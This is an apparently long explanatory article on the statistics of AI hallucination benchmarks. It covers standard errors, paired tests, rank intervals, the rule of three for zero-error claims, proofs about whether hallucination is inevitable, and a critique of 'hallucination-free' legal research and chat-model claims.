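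Consistency may be an even weaker sign of correctness on difficult tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyzed 8,000 runs by agents built on four models and found that agents that behaved consistently on a task were more often right. But on the hardest tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong. This is partly because the study defined hard tasks as those the models got right less than 40% of the time. Consistent agents also did worse than inconsistent ones on hard tasks, but that difference disappeared under looser grading.

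Asking a different model may catch more of these errors than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time. Those models date from 2024, and the overlap could be larger for models that have trained on more of the same text. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) instead examines the inside of the model for signs that an answer is fragile even when it never changes. This requires access to the model's parameters.

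### Models that always decline

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question scores 100% on majority agreement, pairwise agreement and unanimity, and has a semantic entropy of 0. It would also get a perfect score on Rabanser and colleagues' formula. Of these measures, only pass^k gives it zero, because pass^k requires correct answers.

Something close to this happened in the rewording study. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B declined to answer 95% and 97% of the questions in one part of the test. Their labels varied between wordings on 4% to 5% of the questions, compared with 29.7% for GPT-4.1. By that measure they were steadier than GPT-4.1, although they got about 1% or less of the questions right and GPT-4.1 got 38%.

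Leaving declined answers out of the calculation doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the correct answer is 1931, and a model gives it in three of ten runs and declines in the other seven. Its pairwise agreement is 53% if abstentions count as an answer, but 100% if the tester drops them, even though only three replies remain. Another model that answers "1931" seven times and "1934" three times also scores 53%, but it gives three false answers while the first model gives none. A consistency ranking should therefore count conflicting answers separately from cases where the model answered in some runs and declined in others, and it should report coverage and accuracy next to both.

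## Sampling error and agreement between rankings

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience board, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64 at three levels of reasoning effort. The three entries might have ranked in a different order with another 3,000 questions of the same kind, or on another run. Standard statistical methods can estimate how large such chance differences are, and many gaps between scores on hallucination leaderboards are smaller than those differences.

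### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The measured score is then an estimate of the score on the whole supply, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two. For a share p of n replies,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured value about 95% of the time. Fable's accuracy of 79% on 3,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 3,000), or 0.7 percentage points.

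The formula for the net score is slightly different because each reply scores 1, 0 or −1. Its standard error is √((right + wrong − net²) / n), where right, wrong and net are fractions.

| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Value | Replies behind it | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 3,000 | 0.7 | 77.5% to 80.5% |
| Net score | 67 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 64.6 to 69.4 |
| AA hallucination rate | 57% | about 630 | 2.0 | 53% to 61% |

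The AA hallucination rate is the least certain of the three because it is calculated only from replies that were not fully correct, and Fable gave only about 630 of those. It will get less certain as models improve. A model with 95% accuracy and the same hallucination rate as Fable would have only 150 such replies and a standard error of 4 points.

The two lowest rates on the board, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, both round to 4%. If the exact rates were 4.2% and 4.3%, each based on about 1,500 replies, one model would have given 63 wrong answers and the other 64 or 65. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, seven times the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, a tester would need about 640,000 replies from each model.

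Vectara's old leaderboard had the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-5 had 12 bad summaries and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 24, with about 30 other entries between them, but the gap is only just over two standard errors. These counts can't distinguish most of the entries in between from either model.

Vectara gave statistical power as one reason for moving to more than 7,700 articles. For a model with a hallucination rate of 1.4%, this would cut the standard error from 0.4 points to 0.1. But the new articles are also harder, and at a rate of 10% the standard error is still 0.3 points. The new leaderboard separates models better mainly because their rates are now much further apart.

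A standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling questions. Artificial Analysis chose its questions to be hard, so the intervals above apply to other questions chosen the same way. They don't account for mistakes by the grader.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If the two scores come from different sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For accuracies of 79% and 78% on 3,000 questions each, that is 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point gap is very little evidence that one model is more accurate than the other.

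Leaderboards usually give every model the same questions, though, which allows a more sensitive test. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a set with many of them lowers both models' scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the result. The tester takes the number that only model A got right, subtracts the number that only model B got right, and divides the difference by the square root of the sum of the two numbers. This is McNemar's test, a standard method in medical statistics, without the correction for small samples.

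| Only A right | Only B right | Gap in accuracy | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 135 | 1 point | 1.7 |
| 75 | 45 | 1 point | 2.7 |

In the first row, the models disagree on 300 questions, and the gap could easily be due to chance. In the second, they disagree on only 120, and the same gap is good evidence that A is better. Two effort settings of one model probably agree on most questions, so Fable's small gains from extra effort might pass this test. Readers can't check this from the published percentages alone, because the calculation needs each setting's result on every question.

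Pairing is harder for the AA hallucination rate, because two models' rates come from different questions even when they took the same test.

Miller also calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, assuming that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that the tester knows each model's exact chance of success on every question. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a one-point gap takes about 8,700 questions. Under the same assumptions, a test with AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions could reliably detect gaps of about 1.7 points. With one answer per question and a fair amount of variation between runs, the smallest gap it could reliably detect rises to about 3.4 points.

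### When questions come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are sampled independently, but many tests include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

The correction widens the standard error according to how much the scores on questions in the same group rise and fall together. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, which makes the test only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Miller criticizes the report on Meta's Llama 3 models for ignoring such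 groups on reading tests, because its error bars there are probably too narrow.

Correcting for groups of related questions can change the conclusion of a comparison. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. If all 2,500 questions were unrelated, the 2.7-point gap would be more than twice its standard error, even without pairing. With the correction, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

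Hallucination tests have such groups too. For example, SimpleQA has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Jackson and colleagues generated the AA-Omniscience questions from source documents, and questions from one document may be related. If the 3,000 questions came from 600 documents, five from each, and scores on questions from the same document had a correlation of 0.2, Fable's standard error for accuracy would rise from 0.7 points to 1.0. Vectara's test is less likely to have this problem because each article yields just one summary.

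### Other questions and other runs

A score can change because the tester picked different questions or because the model answered the same questions differently. The usual standard error from a single run includes both sources of variation. Averaging repeated runs on the same questions reduces only the second.

Jackson and colleagues gave each question to each model once, and justified this by running a sample of models ten times. For every model in the sample, the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. They don't state the scale, but it is probably −1 to 1, which would make the standard deviation less than half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. One changed answer out of 6,000 moves the published score by at least 0.017 points, so a standard deviation below 0.005 on that scale would require all ten runs of a model to have the same total, which is very unlikely.

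This check covers variation between runs but not the choice of questions, which matters more here. Claude 4.1 Opus's net score of 4.8 had a standard error of about 1.06 points. If runs varied by half a point, the choice of questions accounted for about 0.93 points. Averaging ten runs would have reduced the total only from 1.06 to 0.94, at ten times the cost. One run was a sensible choice, but the figure of 0.005 does not justify trusting a one-point gap between models. The current version has half as many questions, so its runs could vary by up to 0.7 points.

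The high correlation described earlier between models' scores on public and private questions is better evidence about how the choice of questions affects the ranking. But scores on that leaderboard range so widely that the correlation would stay high even if many models ranked next to each other swapped places.

Repeats help more when a model's answers vary a lot. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

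Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead of repeating questions, although it would seem to take less computation. At temperature 0, a model that would have picked the right option 60% of the time picks it every time, and one that would have picked it 40% of the time never does. Answers to the same question stop varying, but scores differ more from question to question. In the example, this triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

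Scores for single domains are much less certain than the overall score. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Each domain had 1,000 questions on average, so a model's net score in a domain had a standard error of about 2.6 points. Two models had to be about seven points apart to differ clearly, unless their answers were paired by question. Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of the questions, about 14 per topic, and warn against using this subset to compare models on single domains or topics.

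### A hundred models at once

A significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive in about one in 20 comparisons of equally good models. A leaderboard with 100 models contains 4,950 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about 250 pairs would still appear to differ.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 4,950 pairs, a gap has to be about 4.4 standard errors instead of 1.96. For two models with accuracy near 79%, compared without pairing, the required gap rises from about 2.1 points to 4.6. The correction is strict and will miss some real differences. A buyer who chose two candidates before looking at the leaderboard doesn't need it.

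Choosing the winner by its score also exaggerates its lead. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 79%, and their scores on the 3,000 shared questions have errors with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the top model would score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy and the bottom model about 1.3 points below. First and hundredth place would be about 2.6 points apart, even though the models are equally accurate. Readers should expect a model that leads by a point to lose some of that lead on new questions.

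### Whether different rankings agree

Adding questions to a test would settle how models rank on that test, but another test might still rank them differently. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led AA-Omniscience but was not in the top 25 on Vectara's new leaderboard, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first. On the AA-Omniscience leaderboard in March 2026, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 18%, less than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

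Data from spring 2026 allow a slightly broader comparison. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to the models, copied rates from Vectara's board in May. Its AA-Omniscience figures for three of these models match the April board of Jackson and colleagues, which is some reason to trust its copying. The table's AA-Omniscience figures come from the testers' own boards, except for Kimi K2.6's net score and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy. The Opus accuracy follows from that model's net score and the AA hallucination rate of 36% that CodingFleet lists. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the March board of Jackson and colleagues, at the best setting where there were several.

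| Model | Vectara hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 57% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 17% | not available |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 27% | not available |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 55% | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 40% | not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% | not available | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 46% | 26 |

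Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For the four models with net scores, the ranks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the squared differences sum to 10 and the rank correlation is exactly 0. For the six models with accuracy figures, the correlation is 0.03.

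These samples are far too small to show that the two boards are unrelated. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and the true value could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The result also depends on which entry for Opus 4.7 is used. CodingFleet has a second one, apparently without adaptive reasoning, with a net score of 14. If that entry is closer to the version Vectara tested, the correlation on four models rises from 0 to 0.6.

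Sampling error explains part of the disagreement. The four models from GLM-5 to Kimi are within 0.7 points of each other on Vectara's board, where the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.5 points. But sampling error can't explain all of the disagreement, because GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by about two standard errors on Vectara's board and loses to it by about eight on AA-Omniscience. The two boards test different skills, so both results may well be right.

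Direct studies of how far hallucination leaderboards agree are hard to find. Google's FACTS Leaderboard comes close because one team ran several tests on the same models, so differences between testers can't explain why its rankings disagree. For the five models tabulated earlier, the ranking on supplied documents has a rank correlation of 0.3 with the ranking on recall and −0.2 with the ranking on search. Five models are again very few, and some have unusually uneven results.

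### How the weights decide a combined score

A combined score replaces several rankings with one, and somebody has to choose the weights. In the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, AA-Omniscience counts for 15 points, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the AA hallucination rate). The table shows how two models from the December board score when the same 15 points are divided differently.

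| Accuracy weight / non-hallucination weight | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Argon (high) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 / 5 (current) | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 7.5 / 7.5 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

Fable leads under the current weights, but Argon would lead if accuracy counted for less than about 9.5 of the 15 points. The data provide no basis for giving accuracy 10 points rather than 9.

The weights can also change. In September 2026, the combined share of the two components rose from 12% to 15% of the index. Raschka, who republishes the index in a gallery of models, records the date of each data pull because Artificial Analysis revises both the tests in the index and the results. Raschka also calculates a score for each category. The non-hallucination rate makes up 5% of the whole index but 20% of the General category, so cutting a model's AA hallucination rate by 50 points would add 2.5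 points to its index score and 10 to its General score.

Some combined rankings don't state their weights. CodingFleet's "composite honesty" table puts GPT-5.4 Mini first, although that model has a Vectara rate but no AA-Omniscience score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best net score, comes third. A ranking presented as combining both tests should not put a model first if it is missing a result from one of them.

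### Rank intervals and tied models

A leaderboard can show the range of places each model could hold, given the evidence. The tester compares every pair of models and counts, for each model, how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. In a list of ten, if two models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its place is between third and seventh.

The table does this for six entries from the December board, ranked only against one another. The "lenient" column corrects for the 15 pairs among these six, which requires a gap of about 2.9 standard errors. The "strict" column corrects as if the entries came from a board of 100 models, which requires a gap of 4.4 standard errors.

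| Entry | Net score | Standard error | Rank interval, lenient | Rank interval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 1.2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 65 | 1.3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 64 | 1.3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 1.1 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 1.4 | 5–6 | 4–6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 1.0 | 5–6 | 5–6 |

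In both columns, the three Fable settings are tied and rank ahead of the other models. Carbon leads Opus by 3.4 standard errors, which is enough to separate them in the more lenient column but not in the stricter one. Even the lenient result is borderline because the published scores are rounded. These intervals are probably too wide, since they don't use paired comparisons of the models' answers to the same questions. Artificial Analysis has the answers to each question and could calculate narrower intervals.

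Under the strict rule, Opus is tied with both Carbon and Argon, but Carbon is clearly ahead of Argon. Tied groups can therefore overlap, and a board that sorted models into separate tiers would have to choose arbitrarily whether to put Opus with Carbon or with Argon. Rank intervals avoid this problem and also show when a new model shares first place with several others.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions and question groups. For comparisons between models, Miller also suggests reporting the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. Artificial Analysis already calculates confidence intervals for GDPval-AA, a test of office work in which judges compare files from two models at a time. A table of paired differences between the top ten models on AA-Omniscience would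 need no new model runs, because the graded answers already exist.

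## What a claim of zero hallucinations would need to mean

Some sellers claim that their product doesn't hallucinate at all. Such a claim may be a clean result, meaning that a tester checked a set of replies and found no hallucinations in that set. It may be a bound, meaning that the hallucination rate is below a stated figure, such as one answer in 1,000, for future replies of the same kind as well as those tested. Or it may be a guarantee that the product can never hallucinate. For an open-ended chat model, a guarantee requires a proof about how the product works, because no test can cover every question that users might ask.

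### What the tester has to state

A clean result or a bound is hard to interpret without seven details.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Kind of error | a summary with no false statements may still contain details that the document doesn't support |
| Population of questions | a model that is always right about capital cities may often be wrong about court cases |
| Settings | search, reasoning effort and instructions can each change the rate |
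| Coverage | a model that declines nearly everything makes few errors |
| Unit | a rate per claim is usually much lower than a rate per answer |
| Grader | a grader that misses errors makes the model look better |
| Number of trials | no errors in 10 replies is much weaker evidence than none in 10,000 |

The tester should also say how many times they ran the test. A model that hallucinates on 5% of questions will get through 30 of them without an error about 21% of the time. A seller who keeps rerunning a 30-question test would need about five attempts, on average, to get a perfect score. Researchers can rule this out by preregistering a test, which means publishing the questions or the method before collecting any results.

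A published 0% may also be rounded. A model with 14 wrong answers to 3,000 questions has a rate of 0.47%, which rounds to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

### The rule of three

The usual formula for the standard error fails when a test finds no errors. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, even if the test had only one question.

A better method starts from the chance of a clean test. Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is p and the tester asks n questions, picked independently and at random from the population. Each reply is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

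(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact bounds, which differ noticeably from 3/n only in very small tests.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
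| 204 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A seller who wants to claim a rate below one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 replies without an error. If the tester finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the seller needs about 47,000 replies to make the same claim.

The trials also have to use different questions. Asking 30,000 times when the Port Ellery lighthouse got electric light would give a very tight bound for that one question and almost no information about any other.

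### Two perfect scores from 2026

Novelcrafter's *NC Bench* tests models on creative writing tasks. Its *Hallucination* board has 30 scenarios and 214 entries, three of which score 100%: Google's Gemini 4 Neon at low and medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at low effort. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the hallucination rate for a perfect score is 9.5%.

Even that bound is too low when a reader picks out entries because they are perfect, since some of the 214 entries may have been lucky. Applying the Bonferroni correction from the previous section to all 214 raises the bound to about 24%. The perfect scores are also specific to a setting, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen gets 97.81% at medium effort.

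The errors that NC Bench counts are also unusual. In one test, the model acts as an editor and checks a fantasy story against a list of facts about its characters and places. The story contains no contradictions, so the model should report none. NC Bench (2026) published a run from February in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported seven. In five of them, the model went on to write that there was no contradiction. In the other two, it wrongly said that the mountain scenery contradicted the coastal setting of a town, though the scene takes place elsewhere. The grading program counts the tags that mark a contradiction and ignores the text inside them, so all seven counted as hallucinations.

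A program that never reported a contradiction would get a perfect score on this test. NC Bench's hallucination category also covers invented content and corrupted output, but most entries score 100% on invented content. A perfect score in the category is a reasonable sign that a novelist's editing tool won't raise many false alarms, though it is weak evidence of whether the model invents dates or court cases.

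The second perfect score comes from HALC-Bench, which asks about figures missing from a long document. Dilmegani reports that Claude Fable 5 answered all 204 questions correctly. A typical question includes the claim that the software company DocuSign reported carbon emissions of 8,700 metric tons for one quarter, when the transcript doesn't discuss emissions. The model scores a point only if it answers "not mentioned".

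The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% if the questions are independent. But they come from 14 transcripts, and questions about the same transcript are probably related. If results for the same transcript had a correlation of 0.2, the 204 questions would give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound would be about 5%.

Fable 5 searched the text as a file, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while the other models had to read the whole text at once. The perfect score is therefore a result for Fable 5 with those search tools. A program that declined every question would also get a perfect score.

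### Errors that the grader misses

The bounds above assume that the grader catches every hallucination. Suppose it catches only 80%, about the share of clear hallucinations that FaithJudge caught in difficult summaries. The grader then flags a fraction 0.8p of the replies instead of p, so the upper bound becomes 3/(0.8n). For 3,000 trials without a flag, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.125%. If the grader caught 20%, the bound would be 0.5%.

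Testers can measure this share by planting known errors in correct replies. If they plant 100 and the grader finds 80, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 72%, which would put the bound at about 0.14%. Even that bound could be too low, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

A grader's false alarms can be used to check a perfect score. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of accurate replies should flag about 30 out of 3,000, even if the model never makes a mistake. The chance that it flags none is less than one in a trillion. If a seller reports zero flags from such a grader, either its false-alarm rate was far lower on these replies or somebody removed the flags afterward.

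Removing false alarms by hand is reasonable. But reviewers who look only at flagged replies can lower the error count and never raise it, so they should also check a random sample of the replies that the grader passed.

### Errors per claim and per answer

Suppose a model makes one error in every 1,000 claims, and the errors occur at random. An answer with 50 claims then has a 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of containing no errors, so about 5% of such answers contain at least one. A seller could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the model's claims are correct, but a customer who reads one such answer every working day would see an error about once a month.

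Counting claims also makes a test look bigger than it is. If a tester checks 60 answers with 50 claims each and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 0.10% per claim (3/3,000) or 5% per answer (3/60). These bounds agree if errors are independent, but a model that misreads a source may get several claims in the same answer wrong. The per-claim bound would then be too low, while the per-answer bound would still hold.

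To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of these long answers contains an error, a tester would have to check about 3,000 answers, containing 150,000 claims, and find no errors.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Researchers have also tried to settle by mathematics whether a guarantee is possible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a minimum hallucination rate for models that have been through pretraining only. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

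hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / plausible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all the facts are true. They also assume that the model writes without a prompt and that statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true.

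With 100 million documents, 20% of the facts seen only once, and a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the minimum falls below zero. A 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues improves on this result and allows for prompts and "I don't know" replies. Its third term is 2/364, which gives a minimum of about 18% for birthdays under the same conditions.

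*Innovation* (2026) concludes from the original theorem that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once the share of facts missing from its training text is large enough, and that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that share.

Both conclusions depend on calibration. If later training makes a model's miscalibration larger than the share of facts seen once, the minimum drops to zero. Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem doesn't show hallucination is inevitable. It also doesn't cover arithmetic, facts that appear many times in the training text, or summaries of a supplied document, which a checker could compare with the source. Published articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must invent references to them.

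*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more sweeping conclusion. It imagines a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and any other answer counts as a hallucination. The proof lists models and constructs a set of correct answers that makes each model wrong at least once. The table does this for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
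|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | yes |

The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model B's, and so on through an endless list of models, so each model gets at least one question wrong. If the questions allow many different answers, a stronger version of this method makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

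The proof shows that no model can learn every possible set of correct answers from examples. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the actual world, because Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after seeing the models' outputs. They argue that the result still matters in practice because people use models as general problem solvers.

One of their more concrete examples is listing every string of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet. No real model can complete this task because it takes far too many steps. A model could still avoid a false statement by replying that the list is too long.

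Xu and colleagues also accept two exceptions. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and their main theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside sources such as databases. Many chat products now search the web, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

Even infinitely many errors may never affect a user. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than a billion characters. There are infinitely many such questions, but nobody asks them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept a version of the proof by Xu and colleagues, but prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made arbitrarily close to zero. Their theorem requires a suitable training method and enough training data of sufficient quality. The amount of data required could be far more than anyone will ever have,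 so the theorem is not evidence that current models have a near-zero probability of hallucinating.

### A system that can't hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, work out sums such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states anything false.

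This doesn't contradict the theorem about calibrated models, because the program isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the program would still hallucinate, but only in an imaginary world where 3 + 8 is not 11, which seems a poor reason to say that a calculator hallucinates.

The example shows that a guarantee is possible in principle, but the program would be useless for most of what people ask chat models. The more questions a system answers from its own general knowledge, the harder it is to prove that every answer is right. Someone who sells a guarantee should therefore say which questions the system can answer, how it recognizes the rest, and who checked the stored answers.

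A guarantee of no hallucinations is also not a guarantee that the model will answer every question. In its summary of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI points out that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model can avoid hallucinating on those questions only by declining to answer them.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

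Legal research companies made some of the best-known claims of this kind in 2023. Their tools search a collection of legal documents and write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) records that Casetext described such methods as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said the methods avoid hallucinations, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) noted that the companies had offered no hard evidence and not precisely defined hallucination.

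*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims. The team, from Stanford and Yale, wrote and preregistered more than 200 legal questions. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4, then checked the answers by hand. In the preprint, an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement.

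LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw and 43% for GPT-4. Only 42% of Westlaw's answers were accurate, so a quarter were neither accurate nor hallucinated, presumably because they were incomplete or were refusals.

Searching real documents probably helped, since the legal tools did better than GPT-4, but their rates were still well above zero. With about 200 questions, the 95% interval for Lexis+ AI runs from roughly 12% to 22%. A much smaller test would have been enough to disprove a claim of zero, because a tool with a 17% rate has only about a 2% chance of answering 20 questions without a hallucination.

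LexisNexis guaranteed its citations, while Magesh and colleagues judged whole answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real case for something the court never decided. LexisNexis could argue that such a citation is sound because the case exists. If the advertisement had named the kind of error it covered, customers could have seen how narrow the promise was.

These rates also may not apply to ordinary use today. The researchers designed their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the tools may do better on routine work. The tests date from 2024, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products tested appear to have been older versions.

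The same article describes a more recent case, *U.S. v. Farris*. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief can't show how often the newer tool fails or how much the lawyer was to blame. Artificial Analysis's newer test of legal work, described earlier, covers general models rather than these products, and even the best model it tested had a rate above zero.

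### A zero-hallucination claim about chat models

In February 2026, the software researcher Martin Monperrus claimed that leading chat models can achieve zero hallucinations. He asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself (Monperrus, 2026, *MonperrusBench*). His results table lists 33 models, and he found no false statements in the answers from 13 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

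Monperrus counted false facts about his own life, so the kind of error is clear and he was unusually well qualified to grade the answers. The settings are partly clear. He used the developers' programming interfaces, set the temperature to 0 where he could, and collected the answers on various dates between April 2025 and February 2026.

Coverage is a bigger problem. The ranking counts false facts but not true ones, so a model can do well by writing very little. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest answer and got a perfect score. Monperrus points out that one model, which replied that no widely known person has his name, had failed in a different way. But the ranking doesn't distinguish a full, accurate biography from a short, cautious one.

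The main weakness is the small number of trials. Each model answered one question about one person, so the 95% upper bound on its hallucination rate is 95%. If every model had a 60% chance of making at least one error, about 13 of the 33 would have written an error-free biography by luck. The models probably do differ, since some made eight or more errors and others none, but the order among the better ones looks partly accidental. For example, GPT-5 made no errors and the later GPT-5.1 made two, while GPT-4o mini made none and the larger GPT-4o made two.

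Monperrus found no errors in 13 answers, which shows that a model can write about a little-known person without making a mistake. But each model gave only one answer, so the results can't put a useful upper bound on any model's hallucination rate, and the statement that some models "did not hallucinate at all" is true only of those single answers. Monperrus plans to add more researchers who can check their own biographies. If a model made no errors in 300 biographies, the upper bound on its hallucination rate would be about 1%.

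### Wording for a defensible claim

Suppose a company wants to advertise a support assistant that answers from its product manuals. It picks 3,000 customer questions at random, and the assistant answers 2,600 of them and declines the rest. Reviewers find no hallucinations. In a separate check, they catch 180 of 200 planted errors, or 90%. The upper bound is then 3/(0.9 × 2,600), or about 0.13% of answers. With those invented figures, the company could write:

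> We randomly picked 3,000 questions that customers asked in November 2026, at most one per customer. Our assistant (version 4.1, standard settings, searching only our current manuals) answered 2,600 and declined 400. Two reviewers read every answer in full and found no statements unsupported by the manuals. In a separate check, they caught 90% of planted errors. Assuming they catch real errors equally often, we are 95% confident that fewer than 0.13% of answers to such questions contain an unsupported statement. We ran this test once. The result does not cover other products, settings or later versions.

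An advertisement with less space could say "No unsupported statements found in 2,600 answers; 95% upper bound 0.13%" and link to the full version.
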